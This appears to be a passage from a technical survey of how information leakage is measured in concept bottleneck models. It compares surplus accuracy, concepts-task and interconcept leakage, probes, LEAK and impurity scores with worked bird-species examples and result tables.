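Surplus accuracy, Λ, shows the effect on a leakage score most clearly. It is zero unless a model beats the best accuracy possible with true concepts. For the class-level labels of CUB, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier identifies the species from the true concepts 100% of the time by learning each species' list. For the image-level labels, 37.5% can stand in for the best possible accuracy. The table subtracts each of these figures from the accuracy of the jointly trained CBMs in the audit, a calculation that neither paper performs.

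| Joint CBM trained on | Species accuracy | Λ if true concepts allow 37.5% | Λ if true concepts allow 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level labels | 58.2% | 20.7 points | 0 |
| Class-level labels | 72.6% | 35.1 points | 0 |

If we measure each model's leakage against the labels it was trained on, the first leaks 20.7 points and the second leaks nothing, although the second is more accurate and had more opportunity to learn species instead of concepts. That zero is also uninformative, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every model gets a Λ of zero on class-level labels, even one that ignores the concepts completely.

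The surplus of 20.7 points is a rough estimate. It ranges from 15 to 33 points across the reference band of 25% to 43%. The accuracy of 58.2% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some of the surplus may come from real visual evidence for the concepts. The definition also requires the best possible predictor, but the 37.5% comes from a trained one, so the calculation may overstate the leakage even if the labels are perfect.

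Scores that examine one concept at a time avoid the automatic zero, since a single yes-or-no concept holds at most 1 bit of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. They still depend on the choice of labels. If a concept is present in exactly half of the species by the class-level labels, those labels carry 1 bit about the species. If image-level labels for the same concept match the class-level ones 82% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions and for every species, they carry only 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. A concept score that carries 1 bit about the species therefore has no task leakage when measured against the class-level labels, but 0.68 bits when measured against the image-level labels. Estimating the information from a finite sample adds further error to these figures.

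### Incomplete concept lists

Even perfect annotations give a zero point only for one particular list of concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes", for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. The other four classes each have their own combination. With the true concept values, a classifier can do no better than identify those four classes and guess within each group of three, which gives an accuracy of (4 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 60%.

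This zero is fixed, because a shirt and a T-shirt are both tops whatever the photograph looks like. A CBM reached 91.2% accuracy, a surplus of 31.2 points. The researchers then added three concepts for the season in which people wear the item. The true concepts now identified every class, so a CBM with the longer list, which reached 92.0%, had a surplus of zero. The two models differ by less than a point in accuracy, and Λ cannot show whether the second model's scores contain less hidden information or the longer list only moved the zero.

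*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that concept lists are usually incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either do badly or get the information some other way. The paper illustrates this with a version of CUB that has only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which serves as the model without leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, whose label predictor also received 500 numbers with no assigned meaning, identified 73.3%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

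The 25.7-point gap partly reflects the 90 missing concepts. A short concept list makes any accurate model appear to leak more, so a high score can come from a poor choice of concepts as well as from bad training.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends checking whether the concept list is complete by training a label predictor on the true concepts. The further its accuracy falls below 100%, the less complete the list. On CUB, the result depends on which concept labels are used, because the class-level and image-level labels disagree. The 112 concepts are fully sufficient under the class-level labels, but the predictor reaches only 37.5% accuracy with the image-level ones.

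### When extra information is legitimate

If the concept list is incomplete, some task information from outside it may be desirable, but authors disagree about how much to allow. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts extra information about the label if it is well controlled, but regards information about other concepts as always undesirable. Its example is a picture of a red apple whose pixels change so that the object is still red but no longer an apple. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* goes further and argues that some leakage is necessary. Saralajew and colleagues also don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy, but they want developers to identify the source before attributing the accuracy to the concepts.

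Graded evidence is harder to classify, because it belongs to the concept but is more detailed than the label. Suppose two species are both labelled "red belly", but one belly is scarlet and the other a pale brick colour, and a model gives them scores of 0.95 and 0.75. The scores separate the two species and the labels do not, so every formula above that compares information about the species counts the difference as leakage. A birder would say that the scores record the belly's colour more precisely than the annotation form allowed.

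A second model might produce the same two scores because one species usually appears on snow. The formulas give both models the same result, even though the extra information in the second model has nothing to do with the belly.

A reasonable criterion is whether a person looking only at the belly could have given the same score. Applying it would require graded annotations, in which people rate how red each belly is, or a test that traces the score to a part of the image. A table of scores and binary labels is not enough.

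### Comparing models without a zero

One reply to all this is that developers rarely need the absolute amount. They want to know which of two models leaks less, and a constant error in the zero cancels out. If M is the amount measured on a model and T is the amount in the true concepts, then for models A and B

(M_A − T) − (M_B − T) = M_A − M_B.

Parisini and colleagues test for leakage by comparing two models. They judge that model A leaks more than model B if both concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage are clearly higher in A, or if one is clearly higher and the other about the same. If one is higher and the other lower, the test is inconclusive. For each pair of equally accurate models described earlier, the test correctly identified the one that leaked more, as judged by what happened when the researchers supplied true concepts. The two models in each pair had the same data, labels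 and list of concepts, so they also had the same T.

The reply fails when T differs between models. Comparing the surplus of a CBM trained and judged on class-level labels with that of one trained and judged on image-level labels requires knowing how far apart their zero points are. The same is true of comparing a model with 22 concepts to one with 112.

It can also fail when T is the same, because most of the scores replace negative differences with zero. On CUB with class-level labels, all models tie at a Λ of zero. When a score averages over several concepts, the replacement can even reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, models A and B have two concepts each, and only the information in the true second concept changes:

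| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the scores of A | 0.9 bits | 0.3 bits | |
| Information in the scores of B | 0.6 bits | 0.7 bits | |
| Leakage if the true concepts hold 0.5 and 0.2 bits | A 0.4, B 0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.5 | A 0.25, B 0.30 |
| Leakage if the true concepts hold 0.5 and 0.6 bits | A 0.4, B 0.1 | A 0, B 0.1 | A 0.20, B 0.10 |

With the first set of annotations B leaks more, and with the second A leaks twice as much as B.

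The most serious problem is that, even when T is known exactly, factors other than leakage move the measured amount away from it. Errors in the concept predictions lower the amount, and legitimate graded evidence raises it. Suppose that model A loses 10 points of label accuracy through concept errors and gains 20 through leakage, while model B makes no concept errors and gains 12 through leakage. A then measures 10 points above T and B measures 12, so A gets the better score even though it leaks more. Comparisons are therefore safest between models that predict the concepts equally well and have the same access to graded evidence, such as two versions of one architecture that differ only in the weight λ.

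## Scores based on mutual information

Two published measures express leakage as an amount of information. Parisini and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compare concept scores with the true concepts, one concept at a time. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* considers all the concepts together. Researchers have to estimate the quantities in both formulas from a limited number of images, and two estimators can give very different results for the same model.

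### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

A concept's CTL is the information its score carries about the label beyond what the true concept carries, divided by the label's entropy. In the four-species example, the graded "black wings" score carries 2 bits about the species, the true concept carries 1, and the species has an entropy of 2 bits, so CTL is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

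Dividing by H(Y) keeps CTL between 0 and 1 but makes the value depend on the number of classes. One surplus bit gives a CTL of 0.5 with four species and 1 / 7.6 = 0.13 with the 200 species of CUB. CTL values from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

Parisini and colleagues set negative differences to zero because a score that carries less information than the true concept is a sign of poor concept learning, not of leakage. Without this floor, the hard "black wings" score that is wrong about cardinals would get about −0.1, and one badly learned concept could cancel out the leakage of another in the average. But the floor biases the results towards positive values. If a concept does not leak, estimation errors push the difference up about as often as down, and the floor removes only the downward errors.

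Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ))).

Suppose the four-species model also has an exact score for "long tail". As calculated earlier, the true concepts share no information, but the graded "black wings" score shares 1 bit with "long tail". The "black wings" score has an entropy of 2 bits and the "long tail" score has an entropy of 1 bit, so ICL is 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71. If the "long tail" score also identified the species, the two scores would share 2 bits and ICL would be 1, the maximum.

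ICL can miss an increase in shared information because each term has its own denominator. Suppose two true concepts have 1 bit of entropy each and share 0.2 bits, while their scores have 2 bits each and share 0.4. ICL is then 0.4 / 2 − 0.2 / 1 = 0, although the scores share twice as much information as the concepts. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) instead divide the difference in shared information by the entropies of the scores, which gives (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1. They also call this version ICL.

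For soft scores, the value of ICL also depends partly on how the software estimates the entropy in the denominator. A truly continuous score has infinite entropy, and the usual substitute, differential entropy, is never positive for a score between 0 and 1. CTL does not have this problem because it divides by the entropy of the label.

### Comparison with interventions

Parisini and colleagues first applied their scores to independently trained CBMs with hard concept scores, which they regard as free of leakage by definition. CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset. The oracle impurity score (OIS), an earlier measure, was about as high for these models as for others that leaked a lot.

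Computing OIS requires training a small neural network for every ordered pair of concepts, or 112 × 111 = 12,432 networks on CUB. Each network predicts the true value of one concept from the model's score for the other. Training is partly random, so OIS varies between runs on the same model. Parisini and colleagues found this variation too large to separate models with different amounts of leakage. A related measure, the niche impurity score, is based on predicting a concept from a group of scores for other concepts. It was high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

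Hard models are an easy test for an estimator because their scores have only two values. For a more demanding test, Parisini and colleagues used soft scores and logits, and trained at least 60 CBMs with different values of λ for each dataset. They compared each leakage score with the label accuracy that a model lost when true concepts replaced all its predicted concepts. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that the leakage score rises in exact proportion to the loss.

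| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
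| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.55. Its average was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for ICL and 0.49 for OIS. ICL had a slightly lower correlation than OIS on three datasets, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores beat OIS on every dataset.

A correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesions means CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. The correlations would probably be even lower among models trained with the same λ, since a small λ both increases leakage and makes corrections less effective. But lost accuracy is an imperfect reference because a model can leak without losing accuracy, so even an accurate measure of leakage would not correlate perfectly with it.

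### The conditional measure

To estimate I(Y; Ĉ | C), what the scores add to the true concepts, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* uses two classifiers. Classifier b predicts the label from the true concepts, and classifier a predicts it from the true concepts together with the model's scores. The estimate is the average, over N test examples, of

log₂ [a(y | ĉ, c) / b(y | c)],

where a(…) and b(…) are the probabilities that the classifiers give to the correct label y.

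In the four-species example with "black wings" as the only concept, b can give the correct species a probability of at most ½. With the graded score, a can reach 1, so the estimate is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Worse classifiers change the result in either direction:

| Probability from a | Probability from b | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 bits |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 bits |
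| 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.15 bits |

True information is never negative, so it cannot produce the last row. That row can still occur in practice because a has more inputs than b and can overfit them.

The measure uses all the scores together, so it can detect leakage that CTL misses. Suppose the decimals of one score hold a random bit, and the decimals of another hold a bit that equals the first for ravens and differs from it for crows. CTL is zero because neither score alone separates the two species, but the two scores together separate them perfectly. It is unclear how often training produces such a code.

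CTL is more useful than the conditional measure on CUB with class-level labels. With these labels, the true concepts determine the species, so the conditional measure is zero for every model.

### How the choice of classifier changes the result

The paper tests its measure on the synthetic data described earlier, with five classes. For the main experiments, the researchers constructed the "predicted" concepts directly instead of training a CBM. They varied the amount of noise and the number of examples (500, 2,000 or 10,000), input features (500 or 2,500) and concepts (50 or 200). In each setting they tried 30 levels of leakage and averaged five runs. The estimate should have fallen as more of the input features went into the true concepts, because that left less information to leak.

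The estimate fell in nearly all settings, but how steadily it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the clearest trend and rarely produced negative values. A neural network with one hidden layer worked fairly well with little noise but became erratic with more. A random forest gave small, often negative estimates that barely changed with the amount of leakage, so someone who used one could conclude that a leaking model had almost no leakage.

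The estimates also depended on the number of features and concepts. They followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. They were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, and fell more consistently with 200. The paper suggests that a narrow bottleneck may leave more room for leakage and make entropy harder to estimate. A difference in scores between two models with different numbers of concepts could therefore come from the measurement as well as from the models.

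Overconfidence is another source of error. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and is right 90% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, its average uncertainty is 0.47 bits. If it gives 0.99 instead, the rare mistakes add so much that the average rises to 0.68 bits, although its choices are the same. To reduce this effect, the researchers used temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence without changing which class it ranks first.

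These experiments test whether the estimate moves in the right direction, not whether it gives the right number of bits. In a preliminary experiment with jointly trained CBMs on synthetic data, estimated leakage also fell as λ increased, as expected. The paper includes no results on real data.

It proposes dividing the estimate by I(Y; X | C), which would give the share of the available outside information that reaches the scores. This would make different tasks easier to compare, but it needs a third classifier that predicts the label from the input, which would add its own errors. On CUB with class-level labels, the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

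### Few images and small differences

CTL needs no trained classifier, but it still depends on an estimator. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method, which uses the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours. Roughly, it checks whether scores are closer together among images with the same label than among images in general. Their test set contained half of the CUB photographs, about 29 per species, so the estimate for each species depends on the spacing of about 29 scores.

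Moreau and colleagues wanted a version of CTL they could use during training, so they chose an estimator that changes smoothly with the scores. It places a bell curve over every score and adds up the curves. Each curve's width is 1.06 × the standard deviation of the scores × N^(−1/5), where N is the number of examples. The estimator blurs score differences that are small compared with this width.

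The effect can be large, as in the four-species example, where the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With 1,000 photographs the curves are 0.094 wide, almost as wide as the gap between crows and ravens, and the estimated information about the species is 1.35 bits instead of 2. The estimate for the true concept is still 1 bit, so CTL is 0.18 instead of 0.5. With 100,000 photographs it would be 0.48. A nearest-neighbour method would separate the species with far fewer photographs, because the closest scores to any crow's score belong to other crows.

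CTL values from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable, even though the formula is the same.

### Concept embedding models

The problem gets worse when a model represents each concept by a vector. Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs with 16 numbers per concept. Computing CTL for these CEMs would mean subtracting the information in a single true value from the information in 16 numbers. An estimator's error depends on the number of dimensions, so part of the difference would be estimation error. Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and compared only the totals, such as I(vector; Y) / H(Y), between CEMs.

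Label accuracy rose with the amount of information about the label in the vectors, but was not related to concept accuracy. When the researchers gave concept learning more weight, or replaced more concept predictions with true values during training, each vector became more informative about its own concept and about the others. Over the same range, the CTL and ICL scores computed from the displayed probabilities fell. The researchers conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors, where a user cannot see it.

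However, a score without a subtracted baseline may include some legitimate information about other concepts. If black wings and black tails usually occur together, a vector that represents the wings more accurately will also be more informative about the tail.

Parisini and colleagues also looked for a subtler fault that they call alignment leakage. During training on simulated corrections, a CEM can learn to put more information about the label into the vector for a concept's true value, which a correction selects, than into the vector for the wrong value. For a photograph of a raven, the "large size" vector might then help to identify the species in ways unrelated to size. They found this pattern on TabularToy and CUB, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesions. A CEM can therefore respond well to corrections because it leaks, so a good response is no evidence against leakage in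 these models.

### Concept accuracy and CTL in multimodal models

Moreau and colleagues studied CBMs that receive both an image and a text. In one experiment, a model sorted news items into sports, music, food and technology using 195 concepts proposed by a language model. Software annotated each item by rating how similar each concept's name was to the image and to the text, and the sum of the two ratings was used as the concept's true value. The model was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a version without a bottleneck.

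The researchers divided the concepts into three groups by how closely the model's scores matched the annotations. Concepts with a poor match had significantly higher CTL than the others. Concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. One example was "athletic performance", whose scores differed between technology, music and food articles early in training for no apparent reason. Later in training, as the error decreased and a penalty on CTL took effect, these differences nearly disappeared.

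The two studies used different kinds of annotation, which is why this seems to conflict with the earlier finding that two models with the same concept accuracy can leak very different amounts. Parisini and colleagues used concepts with the values 0 and 1 and rounded the scores before checking them, so a score could change without affecting accuracy as long as it rounded to the same value. Moreau and colleagues used graded annotations, so any difference from the annotated value counted as an error. With graded annotations, a score that drifts towards the label has both a higher error and a higher CTL.

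Even with graded annotations, a small concept error doesn't guarantee a low CTL. On the news items, an independently trained CBM had an average concept error of 0.045 and a CTL of 0.027. A model trained with the penalty had a larger error (0.079) but a lower CTL (0.005). The comparison favors the second model because its training directly reduced the quantity that CTL measures.

An independently trained CBM has a CTL of 0.922 on AG News, a text dataset, but this seems more likely to be an estimator failure or a misprint than real leakage. A smaller version of the same design has a CTL of 0.028. A value of 0.922 would also mean that almost every concept score identifies the topic by itself. Any two scores would then share that information, so ICL should be high, but it is 0.004.

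### Information that the label predictor does not use

Mutual information measures what an ideal predictor could learn from a score, but a model's own label predictor may be much more limited. In Lockhart and colleagues' four-cluster experiment, the clusters have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1 in order of increasing score. The score contains 1 bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. But a linear label predictor can place only one cut-off on the scale, so it classifies at most three of the four clusters correctly.

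*Measuring What Matters* describes a CEM trained to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types. Whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat helped to determine its type, but the concepts described only six foot shapes, and the test set contained four more. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the CEM's foot vectors to tell pointed feet from flat ones. When they trained and tested it on robots with the four unfamiliar shapes, its accuracy was at least 99%. When they trained it on familiar shapes and tested it on unfamiliar ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four training runs.

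The vectors therefore contained the information, but in a form that a predictor fitted to familiar robots could not reliably use. The CEM's label predictor made little use of it. In one run, switching from flat to pointed feet changed the predictor's output by an average of 8.4 for familiar shapes and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. An information estimate would include all of this extra information, although it hardly affected the labels.

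The conditional measure has the same limitation. It estimates how much information XGBoost, or whichever classifier the researcher chooses, can extract from the scores, which may be more or less than the model itself extracts.

### A near-zero score for an energy-based model

The near-zero CTL of the energy-based model, mentioned earlier, comes from the same robot task. *Measuring What Matters* compared this model with an ordinary CBM, a CEM and a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a range of possible vectors. In a separate test, the researchers rounded some of each model's predicted concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted as present or absent, so a model that relies only on rounded concept values should give the same labels.

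| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change in label accuracy with its own rounded predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

Unlike the leakage scores, the accuracy changes are averages over ten training runs. They cover only robots whose label seemed likely to change after a correction.

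According to CTL, the energy-based model leaks about 30 times less information than the CBM. But the CBM lost no accuracy in the rounding test, so its accuracy there did not depend on any extra information in the decimals. The energy-based model lost 6 points, and 40 to 45 points on three sets of concepts that software had chosen or labelled.

The model encodes the image once and uses the encoding to score the concepts. It also predicts the label from this encoding until someone corrects a concept. After any correction, even one that only confirms the model's own predictions, it predicts the label from the concepts instead. The resulting drop in accuracy shows how much the model had relied on the image.

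This bypass does not affect CTL because the label predictor does not appear in CTL's formula. Replacing the predictor with a network that ignores the concepts would leave CTL unchanged. This also applies to ICL and to the conditional measure when Ĉ stands for the displayed scores.

Adding the image encoding to Ĉ would include the bypass in the calculation, but, as with CEM vectors, one would then have to estimate information in many dimensions from few images.

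*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* mentions replacing the model's concept representation in the formula with the output of its label predictor as an alternative for future work. The measure would become I(Y; Ŷ | C), the information about the true label that the predicted label adds to the true concepts. A four-species model with exact scores and a hidden vector always predicts the right species, so it would get 1 bit instead of 0. The model with graded scores would also get 1 bit, so this version would detect a bypass but could not distinguish it from surplus information in the scores.

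## Tests based on accuracy: probes, irrelevant concepts and swapped parts

Accuracy is easier to measure than information in bits because measuring it requires only predictions and correct labels. Several tests for leakage therefore compare accuracies. In some, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on one part of a finished model. In others, they examine concepts that should be useless for the task, or connect one model's concept predictor to another model's label predictor. Each test detects only some routes of leakage.

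### Probes on scores and vectors

For their audit of CUB models, Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM and a CEM, froze them and recorded their outputs. They then fitted linear probes (logistic regressions) that predict the species from one kind of output at a time: the soft concept scores, the same scores after rounding, and, for the CEM, the vectors. The accuracies give three gaps:

bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − accuracy of the probe on soft scores

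encoding gap = accuracy of the probe on soft scores − accuracy of the probe on rounded scores

embedding gap = accuracy of the probe on vectors − accuracy of the probe on soft scores

In the four-species example, "black wings" is the only concept. The model with exact scores and a hidden vector labels every bird correctly, but a probe on its scores is right only half the time, so the model's bypass gap is 50 points. The model with graded scores has no bypass gap, because a linear probe can also tell the four values apart. Rounding those values lowers the probe's accuracy by 50 points, so the encoding gap is 50 points. The model that scores the wings from the bill has no gaps.

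| Model and concept labels | Own accuracy | Probe, soft scores | Probe, rounded scores | Probe, vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.31 | 13.45 | 16.34 |
| CBM, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.04 | 5.11 | – |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.23 | 0.14 | 5.30 |
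| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.61 | 0.58 | – |

With image-level labels, the probe on the CEM's scores was 15 points less accurate than the CEM itself. The probe on its vectors matched the CEM's accuracy, so the vectors contained the species information missing from the scores. With class-level labels, the gap between the scores probe and the CEM was about half as large. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the CEM relies more on information outside the concepts when the concepts are harder to predict.

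The CBM's bypass gaps are harder to interpret because its label predictor is designed to receive only concept scores, so there should be no bypass. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores, and that this difference may explain part of the gap. They had no equivalent of the vector probe for the CBM that could settle the question.

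The 3.61-point gap in a model without a side route is a rough estimate of the method's error. The CEM's gap with class-level labels, 7.23 points, is only twice that. Its 15.31-point gap with image-level labels is much stronger evidence, because the CBM's gap with those labels is 1.04 points, less than the variation between training runs.

The bypass gap could also detect the bypass that CTL missed in the energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters*. A probe on that model's concept scores would show how much of the model's accuracy those scores can account for.

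### What the gaps leave out

Saralajew and colleagues argue that their probes are strong enough because the probe on the vectors performs about as well as the CEM. This shows that a linear classifier can extract the species from the vectors, but the scores might contain information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. They also built a model restricted to computing each concept score from a small patch of the image. With class-level labels, a probe on this model's soft scores was right 42.8% of the time, and a probe on its rounded scores was right 46.0% of the time. Rounding cannot add information, so the probe on the soft scores must have missed some. Part of the CEM's bypass gap could have the same cause, and fitting a small neural network to the scores would help to find out.

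The gaps also compare parts of a model only with each other, not with the true concepts. A probe on the rounded scores of the image-level CBM identified 52.1% of the birds, while the best classifier on the true image-level labels identified 37.5%. This 14.6-point difference remains after rounding, so the encoding gap of 5.11 does not include it. Some of the difference may reflect visible features that the crowdworkers recorded wrongly, and some may arise because the rounded scores follow the species more closely than the photograph justifies.

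The encoding gaps are close to zero with class-level labels, but this is weak evidence that the decimals contain no surplus information. The rounded scores are already enough to identify most of the birds that a probe can identify, so the decimals can add little. A large encoding gap isn't conclusive either, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about a concept.

Two methods can also disagree on more photographs than the difference in their accuracy suggests. Saralajew and colleagues rounded a CEM's concept scores for each photograph and picked the species whose class-level concept list differed least from them. This method was right for 70.5% of photographs, about 6 percentage points less than the CEM. But its choice matched the CEM's own label for only 79.5% of photographs, so for about a fifth of them, a user who reasoned from the displayed concepts would choose a different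 species than the CEM did.

A probe's accuracy can be informative without any subtraction when researchers compare versions of one design. In the restricted model, adding the label loss to training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The scores predicted the species better and the concepts worse, as expected if joint training causes leakage.

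### Ranking concepts by relevance

The digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues used two concepts that were useless for the task, so any success in predicting the label had to come from leakage. Few real datasets come with a list of irrelevant concepts. The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues replaces the list with a ranking. They order the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, with the weakest first. Then, for every ℓ from 1 to k, they take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers (support vector machines) to predict the label, one from the model's scores and one from the true values. The difference is

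gap(ℓ) = F1 from the model's scores − F1 from the true values,

where F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. With the averaging and rescaling described earlier, the full formula is

LEAK = [1 / (k·Z)] × Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0), with Z = 1 − the average F1 from the true values.

Suppose the task is to separate cardinals and ravens from bluebirds and crows, using the concepts "black wings" and "long tail". The wings are irrelevant, and the tail alone determines the answer. A classifier given only the true value for the wings can reach an F1 of at most 0.67, by always answering "cardinal or raven". A classifier given the graded wing scores instead (0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9) can reach 0.80 with a single cut-off just above the bluebirds' score. When the tail is added, both classifiers reach 1. LEAK is therefore 0.13 / (2 ×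 0.17) = 0.4.

The conditional measure I(Y; Ĉ | C) would be zero here, because the two true concepts together determine the answer. LEAK detects the extra information because it tests the irrelevant concept before adding the relevant one. But 0.4 is too low, since the wing scores identify every species. A classifier that could use more than one cut-off would reach an F1 of 1 from the wing scores alone, and LEAK would be 1. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

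The ranking is straightforward for a label with two values. But with 200 species, there is no natural way to turn the label into a single number, so the correlations depend on how the researcher encodes it.

### Results for LEAK

Debole and colleagues wanted to know whether vision-language models, which relate images to text, can replace human annotators. They compared an ordinary CBM with four models that get concept labels or scores from vision-language models. The tasks were to find a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d), to predict gender from 39 other attributes of celebrity faces (CelebA), and to identify the species in CUB. The table gives LEAK, with the F1 of the model's own labels in brackets.

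| Model | Source of concept labels or scores | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | dataset annotations | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| Naïve | yes-or-no answers from LLaVA | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| LaBo | image–text similarity from CLIP | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| LF-CBM | image–text similarity from CLIP | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
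| VLG-CBM | object detections from Grounding DINO | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor labels tends to get a low LEAK, because its scores predict the label badly for any number of concepts. For example, the VLG-CBM has the lowest LEAK in the Shapes3d column and also the lowest F1.

On CUB, LF-CBM was almost as accurate as the CBM but had a LEAK of 0.01. The baseline is a more likely reason than poor labels, which don't explain this result. If the true concepts were class-level, as is usual for this list of 112, a moderate number of them would already identify most species. The model's scores could then beat the true values only near the start of the ranking, so their average advantage over all 112 steps would be close to zero.

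LEAK measures what a new classifier can extract from the scores, which may be more than the model itself uses. By its formula, LEAK cannot exceed the highest F1 that the new classifiers reach. LaBo has a LEAK of 0.81 on Shapes3d, so at least one new classifier must have reached an F1 of 0.81 or more, while LaBo's own label predictor reached only 0.76.

The separate gaps can be more useful than their average. On CelebA, the CBM and LaBo had nearly the same LEAK. LaBo's gaps were small throughout the ranking, but most of the CBM's leakage appeared to come from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald", so a developer could start by inspecting those two.

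In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) propose another score based on relevance, the Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). They define leakage as a decision that relevant information does not support, a definition that concerns the decision rather than what the concept scores contain. They describe ICC as the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, although the preprint by Debole and colleagues had introduced LEAK six months earlier. Schoen and colleagues use ICC to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes. They report that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

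However, relevant concepts can still carry surplus information. For example, "black wings" is relevant to telling a crow from a cardinal, but its graded score also contains an extra bit of information that separates crows from ravens.

### Impurity scores

The oracle impurity score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2023, concerns only information about other concepts, not about the label. Debole and colleagues give it as

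OIS = (2/k) × Σ (Rᵢⱼ − R*ᵢⱼ)²,

where Rᵢⱼ measures how useful the model's score for concept i is for predicting the true value of concept j, and R*ᵢⱼ measures the same for the true value of concept i. The sum runs over all pairs.

Because the differences are squared, OIS rises whether a score is more or less informative about another concept than it should be. If black wings and black tails usually occur together, a model that scores wings badly will have wing scores that predict black tails less well than they should, which raises its OIS without any leakage. This may be why Debole and colleagues found that OIS correlated strongly with concept accuracy but not with LEAK. On CelebA, the Naïve model had a LEAK of 0.99 and an OIS of 0.16, while on CUB, LaBo had a LEAK of 0.01 and an OIS of 0.15.

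OIS also misses leakage that is unrelated to other concepts. Debole and colleagues give the example of a "blurry" score that picks up some feature of the image's style. If that feature helps predict the label, the model leaks, but its concepts can still be perfectly separate from each other.

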